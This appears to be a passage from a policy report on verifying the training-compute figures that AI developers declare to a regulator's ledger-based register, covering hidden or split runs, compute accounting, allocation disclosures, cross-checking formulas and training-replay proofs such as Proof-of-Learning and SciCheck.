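Guo proposes three levels of trust to protect weaker parties. Courts would presume that data on official blockchains was true, and the other side would need strong expert evidence to overturn that presumption. Data from neutral private platforms would get some initial credit, but the submitter would have to defend it once the other side raised a reasonable doubt. Data on a company's own blockchain would get no presumption. Services that collect outside facts for a blockchain would also be liable for false data caused by tampering or gross negligence.

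The three levels would have a perverse effect if applied to training runs. They depend mainly on who keeps the record, and a government would keep this one, so a developer's unsupported figure of 8 × 10^24 would get the strongest presumption just because the developer had filed it with an official register. A better rule would depend on who observed the computation.

### A lie that nobody can withdraw

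A false statement on a ledger still has some value as evidence. Suppose that two years after the developer files a figure that is too low, an engineer leaves the company and gives the regulator a training log showing 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Because the developer signed the filing, it can't blame the low figure on the regulator's staff. If it also signed a forecast with the same low figure, it would have trouble calling that figure a mistake.

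The regulator would still have to show that the engineer's log was genuine, and the ledger entry can't help with that. The entry helps only once the regulator has outside evidence.

Readers may take an intact ledger as evidence that its entries are true. Suppose a register holds 200 entries, of which 20 are false, and two officials start with the correct estimate that one entry in ten is false. The first knows that the ledger's checks don't test whether entries are true, and still expects about 20 false ones. The second believes that a false entry is ten times less likely to pass the checks than a true one. This raises the second official's odds that an entry is true from 9:1 to 90:1, which implies only about two false entries. If that official cuts back on audits as a result, the ledger will have made false entries less likely to be caught.

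How these effects balance depends on what else the regulator does. Permanent signed statements strengthen its cases if it also audits entries and protects whistleblowers. A regulator that uses the ledger in place of audits would do better with an ordinary database, because people would be less likely to mistake the entries for proof.

Clear labels would reduce the risk. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) argues that a business using oracles needs a trust model, meaning an account of why anyone should believe them. A register could include a short trust model for every field. The compute figure might be labelled "declared by the developer", "confirmed by the data centre's owner" or "measured independently", and only the regulator could change the label. The entry with 8 × 10^24 would then show that only the developer had vouched for the number.

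The regulator could also adopt Article 18's burden of proof and require a developer to support its figure when someone questions it. But a lawsuit has an opponent who knows something about the facts and stands to lose money if a false record goes unchallenged. Most entries in a register would have no such opponent, because a rival or a member of the public would have no particular reason to dispute a figure of 8 × 10^24. The regulator would have to pick entries and ask for the evidence without waiting for a complaint, much as a tax office does with returns.

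## Runs that are never entered

A register is complete if it includes every run that it should. An append-only ledger lets readers check that nobody has removed an entry, but not that developers filed one for every run. A regulator who picks entries from the register and asks for evidence can't pick a run that nobody entered.

In the ledger of eight entries, the root R8 would be the same whether developers had carried out eight runs or nine, because an unfiled run isn't included in any hash. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the missing run, because the operator numbers them as they arrive, so there would be no gap in the sequence.

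Some ledgers avoid this problem because an unrecorded event has no effect. A bitcoin payment that never reaches the blockchain moves no money, and browsers reject a website certificate that carries no log receipts. But a model from an unregistered run works as well as any other. The law could recreate part of this effect by requiring businesses to check that the models they use are registered, as McKernon and colleagues propose, but this requirement wouldn't affect a model its developer uses only in-house.

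### Undeclared, split and mislabelled runs

In the simplest case, a developer trains a model and files nothing. Erben and colleagues treat this separately from under-reporting because a developer who never declares a model escapes all the obligations, not just the extra ones that apply above the threshold. If the developer releases the model, the regulator can notice it and ask for the missing entry, but a model that stays inside the company may leave no public trace.

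A run can also go unregistered when a developer spreads it over several cloud companies. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. They are fairly optimistic about detecting it, given realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do.

Still, a single provider's records may not be enough. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips for 60 days from each of two companies, and each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. Each company can work out that the developer performed no more than 5.2 × 10^24 operations on its chips, about half the EU threshold. The combined ceiling is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but only someone who sees both accounts can tell that a run of that size was possible.

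In the remaining case, the developer records a training run as something else, such as inference (answering users) or idle time. This is harder to find by arithmetic because the hours are still counted and the totals balance. Finding it requires evidence of what the chips were doing, such as the electric current they drew. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used this current to tell declared work from hidden training.

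### Finding a total to compare with

Accountants look for missing entries by comparing the books with a total from somewhere else. If a shop took delivery of 500 bottles, has 100 left and recorded 350 sales, 50 bottles are unaccounted for. For training runs, a suitable total is the number of chip-hours an organisation had available, where one chip-hour is one chip for one hour. This total has to come from outside the register, which contains only what developers filed.

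With such a total, a regulator could calculate

unexplained hours = chips × hours − declared training − other declared uses − idle time.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. It also notes that only a few companies have large amounts of compute, so a regulator would have to do this calculation for only a few organisations.

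The most direct source for the total is an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. In a more technical version, each chip would exchange signed messages with servers around the world, and the response times would show its rough location by limiting how far it could be from each server. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

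Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Distributed training methods are also improving, which lets many small sites act as one large one. Both the seller and the buyer can report a chip sale, as with shipments of nuclear material. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales. An inventory would need updating whenever owners resold, rented out or scrapped their chips, and it would miss smuggled chips.

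For rented chips, the regulator also needs to know who the customers are. Erben and colleagues describe a scheme in which cloud companies would identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute. They might also record each customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the compute. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering, and Executive Order 14110 included a basic version for foreign customers training highly capable models. Knowing the ultimate owners is especially useful for detecting split runs, because two subsidiaries of the same company could otherwise look like unrelated customers. But the scheme doesn't help with developers that own their data centres, since they have no outside cloud company to report them.

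A map of large data centres could cover those developers. Erben and colleagues would build it from public announcements and mandatory reports. They would use satellite images and energy tracking only as a last resort, against companies suspected of persistent fraud. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, each able to do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours. The map would show that Meta could carry out such a run, but not whether it had.

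The minimum size at which a site has to appear on the map also matters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips of this kind. A cluster a tenth of that size would have been exempt, even though it could reach the EU threshold in about a month. Scher and Thiergart, who are concerned with governments trying to evade a treaty, think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because a government could combine groups of perhaps 5,000 chips for a large run.

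Employees are a different kind of source, because an engineer who worked on an undeclared run can identify it. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues leave open whether these reports need further protection. A regulator can't rely on an employee coming forward, but a developer planning to hide a large run would have to consider how many people would know about it.

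### A month in one data centre

Scher and Thiergart call the procedure that combines the total with a record of what the chips did "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities and lets outsiders verify it. The data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips. Over 30 days it has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors have counted the chips, and the owner gives them this account of the month:

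| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 3,600,000 | 50% |
| Declared inference | 2,664,000 | 37% |
| Idle | 504,000 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 432,000 | 6% |

The 432,000 unexplained chip-hours are equivalent to 600 chips working all month. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The unexplained hours are therefore enough for a run of about 6.2 × 10^23 operations.

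That is six times the 10^23 operations at which the hypothetical register starts, so a run that belongs in the register could be missing. But it is only a sixteenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A run that large would need 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly everything the data centre had that month. If the rest of the table is correct, the inspectors can rule out an undeclared run of that size within the month.

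Lost logs, crashed jobs and unsynchronized clocks could all leave 6% of the total unexplained, so the gap isn't evidence of wrongdoing. It is an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden only if the other rows are right. If the inspectors had accepted the idle hours without checking them, the limit would have been 13% of the total, or 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The inference row is six times as large as the unexplained one, so training mislabelled as inference could hide more computation than the missing hours.

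The limit also grows with the number of chips and the length of the period. In general, the largest run that could hide is

C = e × N × t × r,

where e is the error as a fraction of the total, N is the number of chips, t is the number of hours and r is the number of operations per chip-hour. For a company with 100,000 chips over a year, a 6% error leaves room for 7.6 × 10^25 operations. This is below California's threshold of 10^26 but more than seven times the EU's. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the error would have to be under 0.8%. A regulator therefore can't say whether 6% is good enough without knowing the size of the fleet, the period and the threshold.

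Shorter periods help only if the developer can't continue a hidden run from one month to the next. Developers routinely save checkpoints and resume training from them, so a regulator should add up the unexplained hours over a year or more instead of clearing each month separately.

Scher and Thiergart call the final step, showing that too few hours remain, non-trivial for most ways of classifying what chips do. They also found that most of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research. In a December 2026 overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judges the technical tools unready to deploy. Scher and Thiergart say physical access can often substitute for these tools. Counting chips is one example, but checking the inference row would take much more.

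### Verified disclosure of compute allocation

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a version of compute accounting for whole companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland wants this as a first step towards "pacing", deliberately delaying the development of AIs at a given level of capability.

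Auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, which could expose a mislabelled run. They would also have to search for compute hidden from them to verify that there is none, which could expose a run on undeclared chips.

Lifland argues that even rules that don't mention compute need this kind of verification. A company could use chips that nobody monitored to carry out a large training run without the required government approval, or to use a new model internally before a required waiting period ended. Lifland's best guess is that nearly all pacing proposals require verifying both the inventory of chips and their allocation, and he gives his overall confidence as medium. By the same argument, a regulator would need an inventory to know whether a register is complete, though not to keep an orderly list of what cooperative companies are doing.

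A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such a disclosure could work. Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Every entry would give the number of hours, the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
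|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; any agent that started the job, and the jobs and agents it started |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key | Model; amount of text processed; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | An access key | The same details, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; amount of text processed; transcript; which work it monitors |

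The company would leave out transcripts where it had agreed not to retain the data. AI agents now start many jobs themselves, so an auditor could use the links between jobs to trace a large job back to the agent that launched it.

Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would then sort the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI, by whether they help make AI more capable. "Capabilities" work would include training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms, producing or filtering training data, and the internal inference that supports any of these. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. They think the exact definition matters less than making sure that companies can't get large capability gains from work that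 isn't counted as capabilities work.

Finally, the company would estimate its idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, 4% to other research and 2% to customer use that the company later trains on. The remaining 7% is idle.

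The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects, weighted by compute, from the research it had classified as not improving capabilities. If a mislabelled project used a tenth of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would include it with a probability of 96%. If it used a hundredth, the probability would be 26%. The sample is therefore more likely to include large mislabelled projects, but someone would still have to recognise them from the descriptions.

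An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish it where misreporting carries penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their companies' figures more carefully, to avoid accidentally signing a false statement.

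Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only reports its compute has little reason to cheat, but a limit on capabilities research would give it a strong one. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without their leaders knowing. Their biggest worries include companies using outside compute and classifying capabilities research as something else. Both could happen without outright deception, because staff under pressure to meet a target may settle every doubtful case in the same direction. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they aren't doing either.

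They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a forecast, because companies haven't built the system yet and auditors haven't been able to measure its error rate. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any given detail.

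An error of that size could be acceptable for their purpose. The blog post considers a 15% cap on capabilities work. If a company at the cap hid another 6% of its total compute, capabilities work would take up 21%, still far less than the 66% in their example without pacing. The same error is more serious for a register, which has to find individual runs. At a company with 100,000 chips, an error this large could conceal several runs above the EU threshold in a single year.

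The categories are also too broad for a register. "Capabilities research" could cover one enormous training run or thousands of small experiments, and the published percentage would be the same. But the underlying database lists individual jobs, which is the information a regulator would need. The register's rules could require every training job above a certain size to carry its register entry number. An auditor could then look for large jobs without a number and entries with no matching jobs.

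### What a completeness attestation adds

Reilly addresses missing entries in his draft with a signed statement called a Register Completeness Attestation. His register lists AI systems in use, but the form could be adapted to training runs. An organisation would have to state:

- which of its companies, departments and environments the register covers
- how it looks for systems that belong in the register, and over what period
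- which areas it knows this search doesn't reach
- how many active systems are registered, and under which ledger root
- which role in the organisation is responsible for the statement.

It should renew the attestation at least every quarter, and must do so whenever the scope changes.

A signed attestation commits the organisation to a boundary and a search method, so a missing entry inside that boundary contradicts the attestation. Reilly is clear that it doesn't detect omissions. Suppose a developer attests that it has registered every run above 10^23 operations at three data centres. If an inspector later finds an unregistered run at one of them, the attestation was false. If the run took place at a fourth data centre, the attestation was accurate but too narrow, and the regulator should have asked why it left that site out.

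An organisation may even state that it relies entirely on its staff to declare their own systems. Reilly accepts this as a valid attestation but advises readers to treat it as weak evidence of completeness. He recommends comparing the register with independent signals, such as what the organisation pays its suppliers. For training runs, these could include chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills. The count of registered systems is less useful because it comes from the register being checked.

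### Data centres in other countries

A regulator may be able to require entries from companies whose chips it has no power to count. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. But according to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The figure counts data centres, not chips, so the share of compute suited to large runs that is outside Europe could be higher or lower. They also note that only a minority of large clusters and chip vendors are in the EU. Customer identification and mandatory sales reports would therefore depend on other governments, above all the United States, or on enforcing EU law abroad.

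Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers would ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This data could support the figure a developer reports for a declared run. It would do little to show that the ledger is complete, because a developer hiding a run wouldn't request records that would reveal it.

If a run used data centres in several countries, each government could see only part of it, just as each cloud company does when a developer splits a run between providers. To address this, each government could report how many chip-hours a company had used in its territory, without revealing what they were for, and the regulator would compare the sum with the company's worldwide account. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments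 that must cooperate.

For countries that won't share their totals, the regulator could ask the developer to list every site where it owns or rents chips and mark the sites where an outsider has counted them. Someone who read that a company had registered all its runs could then see that, for example, inspectors had counted the chips at its sites in Ireland and Finland but not in Texas.

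## Checking a declared compute figure from documents

A regulator who doubts the compute figure for a registered run can ask the developer for the documents behind it. The regulator can then calculate the number of operations with two standard formulas, one based on the size of the model and its data, and the other on the chips and how long they ran. If the two results are far apart, at least one of the inputs is wrong or missing.

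### Two formulas for training compute

The first formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a word or part of a word. As Erben and colleagues explain, a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

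The formula suits dense models, which use every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so P should include only those.

D counts a token each time the model processes it in training. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the compute figure 164 times too small. The data field in a register should therefore record the number of tokens processed.

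The second formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

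| Input | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Weights used per token (P) | The developer, and anyone who can inspect a published model |
| Tokens processed (D) | The developer |
| Chips (N) and run length (L) | The developer and the owner of the data centre |
| Peak speed (H) | The manufacturer publishes it for each number format, but the developer knows which format it used |
| Utilisation (U) | The developer |

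### Both formulas applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B to try both formulas. The model is dense, with 405 billion weights, and it processed about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Assuming that they all ran for 78 days (6.74 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the second formula gives

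16,384 × (6.74 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

The second result is about 15% higher. Part of the gap comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. The first formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000 tokens. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for attention at these lengths, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The rest of the gap depends on the assumed run length and utilisation. At 37% utilisation instead of 40%, the second formula would also give about 4.0 × 10^25.

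Utilisation is the hardest input to check. Engineers commonly calculate it from the number of tokens the chips process per second, using the first formula:

U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H).

Putting this into the second formula cancels N, L and H and leaves 6 × P × D. The two estimates then always agree, even if the token count is false. For an independent second estimate, the regulator needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity logs.

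Guessing the utilisation is also unreliable. For one model with a billion weights, the European Commission started from 370,000 chip-hours, assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the first formula, a dense model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest token count among the Commission's other examples. The chips may have run far below 50% utilisation, or they may have done some work that the first formula doesn't cover.

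### Comparing the developer's documents

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both estimates and check whether they differ. The regulator could ask for the inputs and make a third estimate from the energy used, which indicates how many hours the chips ran. The technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act already covers known or estimated energy consumption, so this check would need little new law.

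However, honest estimates often disagree. Erben and colleagues examined 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to compare the estimates, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two. They suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance.

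The false entry in the hypothetical register declares 8 × 10^24 operations, half the true figure. Suppose the model has 133 billion weights and processed 20 trillion tokens in training, and the developer used 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 58 days at 40% utilisation. Both formulas then give 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

If the developer submits these true inputs, the regulator will calculate a figure twice the declared one. That gap is far below the factor of ten and no larger than some honest disagreements, but the regulator could still ask how the developer arrived at 8 × 10^24. The developer could account for the figure by falsely reporting 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion.

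| Item | True documents | Documents with half the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 133 billion | 133 billion |
| Tokens | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Chips | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Run length | 58 days | 58 days |
| Utilisation, calculated from tokens | 40% | 20% |
| Estimate from the model | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Estimate from the hardware | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |

A developer can make all the documents agree by falsifying one number, and 20% utilisation is within the usual range. If the regulator asked for activity logs, the developer would have to falsify those too. Averages are easier to invent than a log for every chip, but Erben and colleagues suggest accepting them because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and the full logs would be unwieldy.

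Energy records wouldn't establish whether the declared compute figure is correct. The developer has reported the chips and dates truthfully, so an estimate of chip-hours from the electricity bill would match its documents. The bill would be more useful if the developer had hidden some of its chips or reported a shorter run.

Records from a cloud company would have the same limitation. Erben and colleagues point out that these companies already collect data for billing and performance monitoring. Renting a large group of chips with fast connections between them for weeks suggests a training run. At full speed, the chips in this example could have performed 4 × 10^25 operations, so the run crossed the EU threshold if average utilisation was above 25%. The bill shows how many chips were rented and for how many days, but not whether utilisation was 20% or 40%.

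Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator still relies on what the developer discloses. The comparison is better at catching careless errors, such as a missing training phase or a mistaken token count. A dishonest developer must also keep several documents consistent, which gives an employee or a later inspector more claims to contradict.

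### Which computation to include

Whether a declared compute figure is correct depends on what it is supposed to include. The European Commission's guidelines use two rules. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means the operations that contribute directly to changing the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, providers must use the cumulative amount, which in general covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. A register should state which rule declared figures must follow.

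In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting much more, because they worry that developers will move work into whatever activities the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost under $6 million to develop. They say this figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. Erben and colleagues draw on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Casper and colleagues regard the exemptions in that guidance as loopholes.

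| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Leave out | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out, but count running a frozen teacher during training | Count |
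| Safety work | Leave out purely diagnostic tests | Count training that changes the weights, whatever its purpose | Leave out if it only reduces risks to society |

These choices can change a declared figure as much as a lie can. Suppose an honest developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model's weights, 3 × 10^24 to generate private, reusable training data, 3 × 10^24 to train a teacher model and 2 × 10^24 on failed experiments. Its total is 8 × 10^24 under the rules of Erben and colleagues, 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's and 1.6 × 10^25 under those of Casper and colleagues. The first and last totals match the declared and true figures in the false entry, but here both are correct.

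The case for the narrower count is practical. Erben and colleagues regard discarded experiments as contributing to general knowledge rather than to one model, and every extra category makes reporting more expensive. Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear which project a piece of research belongs to. They would require an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption. A register could use itemised reports without settling which count is right, by recording each category separately and stating the rule used to calculate the official total. The regulator could then recalculate the total if the rule changed, and an inspector could compare all the categories with the chip-hours used.

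Casper and colleagues also exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others. Without a further rule, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its count. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

Reinforcement learning needs care because a model may write many attempts for each one that changes its weights. Writing a token takes about 2 × P operations, and training on it takes about 6 × P. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 26 × P per training token, and the training step is only 23% of that. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, is an extreme case. Choosing a move through search took about 540 times as much computation as training on it, according to Erben and colleagues'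 figures.

Erben and colleagues would count this kind of computation because the training data depends on the model's current state. The Commission's annex doesn't name reinforcement learning. Its general rule seems to cover the model's attempts, and its rule on private synthetic data counts discarded samples. However, the annex exempts the training of reward models, which score the attempts. Explicit wording would help, since developers could otherwise disagree about whether to count a large part of the total.

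Chips can store numbers with 16 bits or, less precisely, with 8, and typically perform twice as many operations per second with 8. The Commission counts operations equally in either format, as do Erben and colleagues. But a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers and used the 16-bit peak speed in the second formula would report half the true figure, so the register should record the format used in each phase of training.

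The Commission accepts any method of estimation if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A declared 8 × 10^24 could therefore be an acceptable estimate for a run that used up to 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the EU threshold. A run that used 1.6 × 10^25 would be well outside the margin, but the regulator can check this only if it knows how much compute the run actually used.

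### Estimates by outsiders

People outside the company have to guess most of the inputs, and sometimes they start from the training cost. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic told an outside writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26-operation model. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations in that time. At $4 per chip-hour, the total falls to 1.1 × 10^25. Both results fit Anthropic's statement, but doubling the assumed rental price halves the estimate.

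Test scores are another possible clue. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform better than their declared compute would predict. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical method for putting models on a common scale even if they were given different tests. This makes it easier to compare models across companies and years, but estimating compute from a score also requires knowing how efficient the developer's methods were. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves in less than five months. A high score for a model declared at 8 × 10^24 could therefore mean that the developer lied, or that its methods were five months ahead of what the regulator assumed.

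Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A regulator who inferred the size of each pre-training run from those scores would conclude that the runs had grown, when they might not have.

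In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

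One of the forum's users, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. He had assumed about 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives that total by the first formula. After Kaplan's statement he suggested about 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. He also changed the assumed number format from 8-bit to 16-bit and revised his assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. The new values are plausible, as the old ones were, but the two totals differ by a factor of four.

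Kaplan's statement is a developer's report about its own models. It places most of them below the level at which California and New York apply their frontier rules, but it doesn't establish the figure for any particular model. Kaplan is in a far better position to know than the forum's users, and the statement may well be accurate. Nesov's revised estimate doesn't independently support it, though, because he chose the new assumptions to fit what Anthropic had said.

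Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how the company allocates its compute. This access would let them compare a declared training compute figure with the job records instead of estimating it from prices and test scores.

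## Checking that the recorded training took place

The developer with the false entry made its documents agree by changing one number, the token count. Faking the training itself would be harder. Suppose the developer had to save the model's weights at intervals during the run, along with a list of the data it used in between. An inspector could load one saved copy, repeat the next few steps on the same data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. This check is called replay. If the developer also files a hash of each saved copy during the run, it can't rewrite the record later to suit the inspector's questions.

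### Proof-of-Learning and its forged logs

The idea goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps a log of the weights at various points in training, the data used to reach each point, signatures of that data, and settings such as the model's architecture. As with Bitcoin, the aim was to stop anyone from claiming the work without doing about as much themselves. A thief who had copied a finished model would have no log, and producing one would take a lot of computation. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a regulator as an example of who might check such a log.

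The inspector starts from one logged set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next logged set, and accepts that stretch if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is the replayed result, W is the logged one, d is the distance between them and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because chips round their results, and the same step can come out slightly differently the second time. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the inspector should set it above the error that rounding causes but far below the distance between two separate runs of the same procedure.

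The tolerance also makes forgery possible. A distance reduces all the weights to a single number, so several different sets of weights can pass, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* points out. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a trainer could replace the data in a log with other data that produces almost the same updates, so that the log names a dataset the trainer never used. According to Nguyen and colleagues, two later studies, one of them *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that an adversary could construct passing logs for less than the cost of honest training.

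The developer with the false entry has the opposite aim to the thief's. It used 1.6 × 10^25 operations but declared only 8 × 10^24, so it would want a log that reaches the same final weights in the declared number. A forgery that did this and took little compute to produce would suit it well.

### Random replay in SciCheck

SciCheck, the November 2026 system by Nguyen and colleagues, makes the trainer commit to its log during training. Runs that start from different random weights end with different final weights, so a verifier can't check a run by retraining the model and comparing final weights. But it can repeat a short stretch of the training if it has the same data and the exact state from which that stretch began.

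The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, it saves the starting state, the list of data batches and the weights at the end. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it hashes what it has saved into a Merkle tree and puts the root on the ledger. The verifier draws segments at random only after the root is on the ledger, using a number that didn't exist before then, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest, which reduces the storage it needs by a factor of 5 to 17.

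The verifier checks each segment against the root, re-runs its 50 steps and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the end weights the trainer committed to, and ŵ is the end weights from the replay. An error of 0 is a perfect match. If the trainer skipped the segment and committed to the starting weights again, the error is 1. SciCheck normally sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier finds when it replays its own training run.

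SciCheck also has a check that needs no replay. The verifier trains a reference model and records statistics for every batch, such as the size and spread of the gradients, which determine how each weight changes. Software then looks for signs that the trainer's statistics differ from those of honest training.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both checks on 2,700 training runs of three small networks. One classified particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. Each network came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some trainers were honest. Others reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped early and made up the rest of the record. Those who stopped early repeated the statistics from their last honest epoch with a little noise and repeatedly committed to the same weights.

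Together, the checks rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. They also wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest cat-and-dog runs, but no honest runs of the other two networks. The only cheating runs they missed were fabricated, and the replay check caught nearly all the fabricated runs that were detected.

| Share of the run fabricated | Most that should pass 10 replays | Share that passed |
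|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

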